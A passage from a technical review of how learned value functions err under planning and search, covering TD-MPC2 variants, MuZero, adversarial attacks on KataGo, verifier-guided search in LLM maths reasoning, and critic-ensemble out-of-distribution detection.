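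The planner's recorded actions also become outdated as training continues. Replanning for every training sample would be too slow, so the agent replans for 20 samples after every ten updates and stores the results. With batches of 256, that is 0.8% of all samples. Replanning less often clearly hurt performance, whereas replanning more often helped little. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that plain imitation was enough, but the two agents also train their critics differently.

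On the DM Control tasks, the resulting network performed almost as well as its planner. On seven difficult locomotion tasks, Bootstrapped MPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a set score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

A better network could help by suggesting better sequences to the planner or by improving the critic. Wang and colleagues separated these effects on Dog Run and Humanoid Run. They first added an imitating network to TD-MPC2 to propose sequences, while the critic still evaluated the original network. Performance did not improve, whether the new proposals replaced the original network's or supplemented them. When the critic evaluated the imitating network instead, performance rose, and it rose again with the one-step targets from the model. This is good evidence that the terminal value was the bottleneck on these two tasks.

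Imitation addresses two kinds of value error, and the experiment does not show which one mattered. TD-MPC2's critic may have overestimated the policy network's actions. But even an exact critic would have given the values of a weak policy network, which are lower than the planner's values and may rank states differently.

### Taking the minimum of ten critics

Chang and colleagues object that the planner is an unstable target for imitation. They found that its chosen actions changed much more between checks 1,000 steps apart than the policy network's did. They leave the network's training unchanged and lower the value estimates instead. Their agent, MRS.Q, is MR.Q with TD-MPC2's planner and ten critics. It uses the lowest critic estimate both in the training targets and as the terminal value. TD-MPC2 uses the lower estimate from two randomly chosen critics in training and an average in planning.

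MRS.Q also normalises its latent states to limit drift in rollouts, gives more weight to predicting the end of an episode and drops the exploration noise. Replacing the normalisation lowered scores on Gym and DM Control but raised them on HumanoidBench, so the normalisation can't explain the improvement on HumanoidBench.

The next table gives average scores after a million steps. A Gym score of 1 matches TD3's performance, and the other columns show episode scores divided by 1,000. BOOM (Zhan et al., 2025), another extension of TD-MPC2, trains the network to choose actions closer to the planner's.

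| Agent | Gym | DM Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q (no planner) | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Bootstrapped MPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

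MRS.Q has the highest score on three of the four benchmarks, with its largest lead on the humanoid with hands. On DM Control, Bootstrapped MPC scores 0.86 to MRS.Q's 0.81, and even MR.Q without a planner scores 0.84. Using ten critics recovered most of the score lost to planning there, but the agent would still have done slightly better without the planner. Imitating the planner can evidently work well even though the planner's actions change, but it also reduced TD-MPC2's score on the humanoid without hands from 0.58 to 0.40.

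MRS.Q's gain over MR.Q on Gym is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. The comparison on HumanoidBench is complicated because MRS.Q chooses a new action at every simulator step, while MR.Q repeats each action once. Planning is also slow. A million steps on HalfCheetah took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 with MR.Q and ten critics, and 53 with MRS.Q.

### How much pessimism planning needs

Further tests support overestimation as a cause of the harm. With two critics instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. With ten critics, using the lower of two random ones in the targets lowered the score by 0.49 on Gym and 0.19 on the humanoid with hands. Pessimism during training alone was not enough. When training still used the minimum of the ten critics but the terminal value used their average, the score fell by 0.19 on the humanoid with hands. For Gym, the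 paper's summary gives a drop of 0.33, but the scores for the individual tasks imply 0.72.

The same tests also show a cost that the averages hide. The table gives final scores for different numbers of critics.

| Task | 2 critics | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (Gym) | 1,028 | 3,561 | 5,699 | 5,917 |
| Humanoid (Gym) | 4,425 | 7,366 | 10,526 | 10,486 |
| Humanoid stand | 464 | 814 | 915 | 915 |
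| Acrobot swing-up | 604 | 516 | 468 | 304 |
| Hopper hop | 379 | 362 | 267 | 149 |

The best number of critics depends on the task. The first three tasks need many, but performance on the last two falls with each increase. Lin and colleagues had warned that conservative critics could make a planner explore too little, though they were referring to methods such as CQL. Reduced exploration could plausibly explain the last two rows, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

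Overestimation can't be the only difference between the agents either. When Chang and colleagues had TD-MPC2 use the minimum over ten critics, its scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.11. On Gym, the confidence interval for the gain included zero, and TD-MPC2 remained far behind MR.Q.

Dream-MPC applies pessimism to the search itself. It takes five sequences from the policy network, improves each with a single gradient step through the model and executes the first action of the best one. This needs 15 model evaluations instead of 9,216. At each step of a sequence, it subtracts a penalty based on disagreement among the critics:

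$$0.01\times\mathrm{mean}(\hat Q_1,\dots,\hat Q_M)\times\mathrm{std}(\hat Q_1,\dots,\hat Q_M)$$

With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the penalty is 5 per step. Multiplying by the mean scales the penalty to the task, but if values are negative, it turns the penalty into a bonus for uncertainty.

Dream-MPC raised the average score on eight DM Control tasks from 711 to 725 when used with trained Bootstrapped MPC agents. With TD-MPC2, it scored 433, which was better than the network alone (367) but far below the usual planner (657), so a gradient step from a weak proposal did not replace a broad search in that case.

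The evidence for the penalty is mixed. Removing it from Dream-MPC with Bootstrapped MPC barely changed the scores on three of four tasks and raised the success rate on the fourth from 67% to 100%. Spieler and Behnke attribute the penalty's small benefit to Bootstrapped MPC's smaller value errors. That is plausible, but TD-MPC2 has larger errors, and adding the penalty to its usual planner still lowered performance on all three benchmarks. The penalty was more useful when the gradient-based planner also collected the training data. Pessimism may have to influence the critic's training or data to be effective, since a penalty during planning leaves the critic's errors in place.

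Spieler and Behnke also varied the planning horizon. Longer horizons sometimes hurt performance, possibly because the model had to predict further ahead than in training. This agrees with the lookahead bound, whose model term grows with the horizon.

### Tree search in MuZero

MuZero also plans with a learned model and terminal values, but it builds a tree of actions instead of sampling whole sequences. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows the tree down to a new leaf. The critic estimates the leaf's value, and the search updates the average value of every action on the path. In simplified form, each step down the tree takes the action with the highest

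$$\hat Q(s,a)+c\,P(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

Here N(s) and n(s, a) count the visits so far, and c sets the amount of exploration. The policy prior P(a | s) is the probability that the policy network gives to action a in state s.

MuZero has less policy mismatch than TD-MPC2 because its network learns to imitate the search, as in Bootstrapped MPC, and its critic learns from episodes in which the search chose the actions. Older episodes still come from older searches, so later agents based on MuZero repeat the search for nearly every training sample. Bootstrapped MPC avoids this extra computation.

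Averaging limits the influence of a single bad estimate. Without discounting, if one of 50 simulations ends in a leaf that the critic overestimates by 10, the average at the root rises by only 0.2. But a high estimate also leads to more simulations in the same part of the tree, so an error shared by many similar states can still dominate the search.

MuZero computes its training loss on recorded actions, so the loss gives little information about how accurate the model's predictions are for other actions. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the learned model becomes less accurate when it evaluates policies that differ from those that collected the data. This limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. They also found that the policy prior reduces the effect of these errors by steering the search towards actions for which the model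 is more accurate.

Under the selection rule, a low prior can keep the search from trying an action. Suppose estimates lie between 0 and 1, a familiar action is worth 0.5, and an untried action starts with an estimate of 0. With c = 1.25 and a prior of 0.001, the untried action's score is still below 0.01 after 50 simulations. The search never visits it, so any overestimate the model or critic would make there has no effect. With a prior of 0.2, and 0.8 for the familiar action, the search tries it after about ten simulations.

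The same restriction applies to good actions. If the best action has a prior of 0.001, the search misses it, and the network then learns to imitate a search that never tried it. MuZero adds noise to the prior at the root during training, so the search occasionally tries such actions. TD-MPC2's planner is much less restricted, because it samples 488 of its 512 action sequences from a distribution that starts out very wide. It can find actions that its policy network would never propose, but it also queries the model and the critic on inputs much further from the data.

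## Value functions on new inputs after training

Once training ends, the critic's weights stay fixed, so an error can no longer spread from one estimate to others through bootstrapping. However, a search can still pick out the states that the critic overestimates.

Suppose a critic is exact on 99.9% of the end states a search might consider and overestimates the other 0.1% by 50, enough to place them above all the rest. Its mean error is only 0.05. A search that takes the best of n independent candidates chooses an overestimated one with probability

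$$1-0.999^n$$

Suppose a critic overestimates one state in 1,000 by 50, enough to rank it above any accurately valued state, and makes no error on the rest. If a planner draws candidate states at random and picks the one with the highest estimated value, the chance that it picks an overestimated state is 9.5% with 100 candidates, 40% with the 512 that TD-MPC2 compares in each round, and 99.995% with 10,000. The average error of the chosen state rises from 4.8 with 100 candidates to 50 with 10,000, although the critic is the same. Without further training, the critic repeats the error every time it evaluates the same state.

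Real searches differ from this calculation in several ways. Their candidates are rarely independent. If 10,000 candidates fall into 100 groups and all members of a group share the same error, the probability drops back to 9.5%. A policy prior, as in MuZero, can steer the search away from overestimated states, while high value estimates can draw it towards them. A search can also look past an overestimated state. If it reaches the end of a game, the true outcome under the rules replaces the critic's estimate, so more search can correct errors as well as select for them.

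### Misjudged positions in Go

Go is a useful test because its rules are a perfect model, so any error must come from the learned networks. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a tree search much like MuZero's, but with the real rules. Its policy head proposes moves and its value head estimates the probability of winning. The value head is a value function in the strict sense, with a reward for winning, no discounting, and KataGo's self-play as the target policy.

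In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could query its network and used it to predict KataGo's replies. They lose to human amateurs, so they do not beat KataGo by playing Go well.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules it was using. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's own value head predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's games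 against itself contained nothing like them.

A little search removed this error. With eight simulations (visits) per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard adversary. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of games at eight visits, but only 8% at 16. Such a short search could probably find the true outcome because it was only one move away.

The second adversary exploits an error that takes much longer to show. It leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million (the last two over 50 games each). KataGo is already much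 stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

With more search, KataGo may lose less often because it is less likely to build rings, not because it judges positions better. To test this, Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and went back to the last position in each from which KataGo could have won. It had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The adversary had apparently learned to set deeper traps. In games that KataGo lost at ten million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games with less search.

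KataGo's own search thus mostly corrected the value errors, while the adversary's training selected for them. The win rates measure what a determined opponent can find, but give little evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary games, where KataGo is far better than any human.

### What retraining repaired

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this training and two further defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

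| Network | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, May 2023 | original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| | ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| | ring attack, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
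| | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining often fixed little beyond the positions it covered. In each of the nine rounds of retraining, the new KataGo network soon beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but the next adversary usually found another variant of the ring. The variants differ in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and humans find them about equally easy to defend against. The gift attack exploits a new kind of error, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

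The defences still increased the compute needed for attacks, and several attacks became much less effective when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The vision transformer was also vulnerable, which rules out convolutional networks as the cause and leaves self-play training as a likely one.

### Scorers for partial solutions

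A language model that solves a problem step by step can also use search. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next step, and the model of the environment is again perfect because each step only adds text. Unlike in Go, search usually doesn't reveal the true outcome, because even a finished solution needs an estimated score unless a program can check it.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the value of a partial solution is

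$$V^\pi(\text{partial solution}) = P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{partial solution},\,\pi)$$

where π is the language model that writes the rest. An outcome value model estimates this probability from the results of sampled solutions. It is a value function in the strict sense, but for a language model that samples freely, not for the search that uses the scores. TD-MPC2 has a similar policy mismatch.

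A process reward model differs from a value function because it estimates whether each step is correct. Restating the problem, for example, is a correct step but brings the solution no closer. Some process reward models learn from labels obtained by completing the solution many times from each step. This makes them closer to value functions, but the values they estimate are specific to the language model that wrote the completions.

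### When wider search solves fewer problems

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent attempts. At each step, their search generated eight times as many candidates as it kept. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. The table shows the percentage of problems the search solved minus the percentage solved by the same number of independent attempts, for a seven-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark. Level 5 is the hardest.

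| Problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 | Process model, 1 | Process model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search improved results when it produced one solution but worsened them when it produced 32, even though the 32-solution search generated 256 candidates at every step and so needed far more computation. Leaving a difficulty level out of training increased the harm from search at 32 solutions by 6 to 9 points with the outcome model, but by only 1 to 2 points with the process model, which was already performing badly.

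Yu and colleagues attribute 77% to 89% of the failures with the outcome model to selection, meaning that at some step the search had candidates that could lead to the correct answer but kept none of them. On MATH, they counted a candidate as able to reach the correct answer if at least one of 16 completions succeeded. This test is noisy when success is rare. If 64 candidates each have a 1% chance of success per completion, the eight that the search keeps will all fail the test 28% of the time, even though no other choice would have been better. Some of the selection failures on hard problems may therefore not be due to scoring errors.

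A second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, replaced the ranking with random selection weighted by the scores. At the weakest weighting, the highest-rated candidate was at most about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as the lowest, assuming scores between 0 and 1. On both sets of problems absent from training, this almost uniform selection kept a promising candidate 11.2 percentage points more often than the ranking did. Part of the advantage probably comes from variety, because the eight top-rated candidates may share most of their text and therefore the same mistake.

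### Replications and counter-evidence

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a maximum useful beam width from the overestimation caused by choosing the highest score. This width grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the quality advantage of correct paths and σ is the scorer's noise. As a rough explanation, the largest of k normal errors is about σ√(2 ln k), which exceeds Δ once k passes e^{Δ²/2σ²}. This threshold is about 1.6 when Δ = σ, 7 when Δ = 2σ and 90 when Δ = 3σ, so a modest gain in accuracy allows a much wider search. When Dalal and colleagues scored paths by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the language model, search didn't help at any width they tested.

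Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, partly replicated the decline with a different model, measuring final-answer accuracy. Their scorers were trained on MATH problems. Beam search remained competitive on MATH as the budget grew, but on harder mathematics and on science questions it got worse beyond about three to five beams, though each of these tests used only 100 problems.

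They also compared the two types of scorer directly, starting from the same pretrained network. The next table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MATH | Science questions | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled solution | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 |
| Beam search, chance of a correct answer | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 |
| 25 solutions, weighted vote | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 |
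| Their method | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 |

Beam search guided by step correctness did slightly worse on average than a single attempt, while generating 34 times as much text. The scorer that estimates a value did much better, so some failures of process reward models come from estimating the wrong quantity. The method of Fadeeva and colleagues accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on both scores. It generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote, so it never relies on a single highest score.

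The clearest counter-evidence is in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They trained a value model on 2.5 million solutions completed by one fixed language model. On four mathematics competitions, with a budget of 256 solutions, search guided by this model reached 45.7% accuracy, against 43.2% for a vote weighted by the model's scores and 39.7% for a plain majority vote. Choosing the intermediate text at random instead of by value lowered accuracy, so the value estimates helped the search.

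Two features of this search may have protected it. First, it kept half of the candidates after every 4,096 tokens, or about three times per solution, whereas Yu and colleagues kept one in eight after every step. Selecting more often, in shorter blocks, lowered accuracy. Second, the search ended with a weighted vote. The benefit of searching disappeared when it instead returned the highest-scoring solution. A vote is less sensitive to a single overestimated solution, because other solutions must also reach the wrong answer for it to win.

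The same value model helped the largest language model least. The gain over a majority vote was 6.0 points for the model that had completed the training solutions, 5.9 for one about five times as large and 1.4 for one about nine times as large. Wang and colleagues suggest that the largest model's solutions were too unlike the training data. However, the budget also fell from 256 solutions to 128 and then 64 as the models grew, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift.

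Other remedies let the search revise its choices or take uncertainty into account. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) reports that backtracking during sampling can reduce the amplification of a scorer's errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) use the value model's uncertainty to help decide which candidates the search keeps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of problems solved from 85.8% to 90.5% with 16 solutions per problem.

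### Changes to the environment after training

A critic can become wrong even when its inputs resemble its training data. The robot with a 1% chance of failure per step has a value of 50.25. If the floor becomes slippery and the chance of failure rises to 5%, the value falls to 16.8, but a critic whose inputs don't indicate how slippery the floor is still estimates 50.25. If only the colour of the floor changes, the true value stays at 50.25, and the error depends on how the critic generalises to the new colour. If the task changes, the critic still estimates returns for the old rewards.

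The critic may still rank actions correctly even though the robot's return is lower on the slippery floor, for example if every action has become riskier by the same amount. Checking whether it does requires measuring the value error for several actions. The protocol that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger used during training would also work here, with returns measured in the changed simulator.

Few studies of learned models test them on new inputs after training. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the dynamics moderately or severely at test time and reports average returns. *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports the model's prediction error in the test environments. *AnyGoal* (2026) trains world models on one set of goals, tests them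 on others, and reports prediction error and planning success. It notes that prediction error can be low even when the model misses small changes in an image that matter for the task.

*What model does MuZero learn?* comes closer, because it defines a value prediction error separately from the agent's score. It compares the rewards that the learned model predicts for a policy, over a limited number of steps, with the rewards that the policy would actually collect. However, the study changes the policy, not the environment. The comparison of KataGo's predicted and actual results directly tests a fixed critic on unfamiliar inputs, but the rules again stayed the same. It is therefore largely unknown how much of the return lost after a change of dynamics or appearance is due to the critic, and how much to the model or the policy.

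### Disagreement between critics as a warning

An agent that can't avoid value errors might still be able to detect them. A common approach is to treat high variance among several critics' estimates as a sign of error, because the critics should disagree more on states far from the training data.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) bounds the value error theoretically by a multiple of the change in the environment's parameters, and concludes that large disagreement corresponds to a large value error. This conclusion relies on the training objective, which keeps the variance low on familiar samples and lets it rise on deliberately shifted ones. That objective gives less reason to expect disagreement under changes unlike those in training.

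An alarm triggered by disagreement among critics will sometimes be wrong, even when the critics tend to disagree more on unfamiliar states. For example, if five critics have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar states and 2 on unfamiliar ones, their estimates will sometimes be closer together on an unfamiliar state than on a familiar one.

| Alarm when the variance exceeds | False alarms on familiar states | Missed unfamiliar states |
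|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 59% |

The lower threshold gives about 90 false alarms in 1,000 familiar steps, and the higher one misses most of the unfamiliar states. Adding critics would reduce both false alarms and missed states, but only if the critics' errors are independent.

Disagreement among critics can't reveal an error they all share. On the slippery floor, every critic would still estimate about 50.25, although the agent could detect the change by comparing predicted with observed transitions. The ring attack in Go may be another example. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any adaptation. A human expert used the same strategy to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Separately trained networks can evidently misjudge similar positions, so an ensemble of them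 might agree on the wrong value, although neither Go study measured disagreement.

Experiments support using ensembles mainly to detect changed inputs. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that ensembles worked reliably in value-based agents and became more accurate as the change grew stronger. Concrete dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, did not show increased uncertainty on changed inputs. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered the physics of some tasks and corrupted the images in others. Of the three methods they tested, ensembles performed best.

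Dropout may be more useful for language models. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* that process reward models were uncertain and unreliable on unfamiliar solutions. They report that a search using dropout to estimate this uncertainty reduced the effect of the models' errors.

Detecting a changed input does not reliably detect a value error, because a critic may be wrong about a familiar state or right about an unfamiliar one, in which case the alarm is false for practical purposes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) accordingly treats disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty due to limited data, not as a complete measure of abnormality. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how likely each transition was forwards and in reverse, and found that this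 more elaborate signal had no advantage over the forward likelihood alone, which raised the alarm sooner.

The harm from a mistake depends on how the agent uses the alarm. If the alarm stops a robot, frequent false alarms cause needless shutdowns and lead operators to ignore it. In a search, rejecting a good candidate often does little harm because similar ones remain, but the chance of missing at least one bad candidate rises with the number of candidates. If the alarm catches 90% of the overestimated end states in the opening example, the ones it misses still make up 0.01% of candidates. At least one of these would appear among 10,000 independent candidates 63% of the time, and the search would then choose one of them.
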